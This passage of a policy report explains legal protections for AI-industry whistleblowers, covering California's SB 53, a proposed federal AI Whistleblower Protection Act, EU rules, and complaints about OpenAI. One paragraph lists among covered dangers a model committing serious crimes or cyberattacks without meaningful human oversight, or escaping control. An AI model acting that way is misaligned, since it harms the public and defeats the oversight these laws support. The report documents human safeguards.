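Legislators can make it safer for employees to speak, though they can't give them savings or allies. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported suspected breaches of the law to the authorities or their superiors, but AI workers often fear dangers that are not illegal. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, partly protects workers who report such dangers.

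The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act expands whistleblower protection in two ways. It creates new duties, so there are more breaches to report. For example, the largest developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and an employee who reports that her company is ignoring its plan now has legal protection. The Act also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law.

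That extra protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. Most safety staff probably qualify, but researchers who train models, as Coxon did, might not.

The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This part of the law would not cover an engineer who feared that a chatbot was slowly harming teenagers.

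SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). This would weaken an agreement like the one OpenAI once gave departing staff. But the law protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, not to journalists or outside evaluators. It therefore would not obviously have helped Daniel Kokotajlo to criticize OpenAI in public, or helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in October.

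Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the company's response, and inform the board every quarter. Informing the board makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics had wanted stronger safeguards. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more, since an employee can claim damages and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the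 employer.

### Proposals in Washington and rules in Europe

No federal law specifically protects AI workers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed the bill.

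In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's original bill the strongest proposal and say the amendment strengthens it by covering contractors as well as employees. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

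In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, whereas SB 53 does not. That omission could matter a good deal in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. But because the directive mainly covers breaches, it gives less protection to someone who fears a danger that no rule forbids.

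### Has anyone used these protections?

No employee is widely known to have brought a claim under SB 53. Employees may still be using the law, since an anonymous report to a company or a confidential one to the attorney general could achieve its purpose without becoming public.

The best-known complaint under the Act came from outside the industry. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not say whether it was investigating.

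In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the company's confidentiality agreements violated existing federal whistleblower protections. AIWI reports that the regulator has not disclosed any action. But five senators wrote to Sam Altman about the complaint, and AIWI credits the affair with influencing both SB 53 and Grassley's bill.
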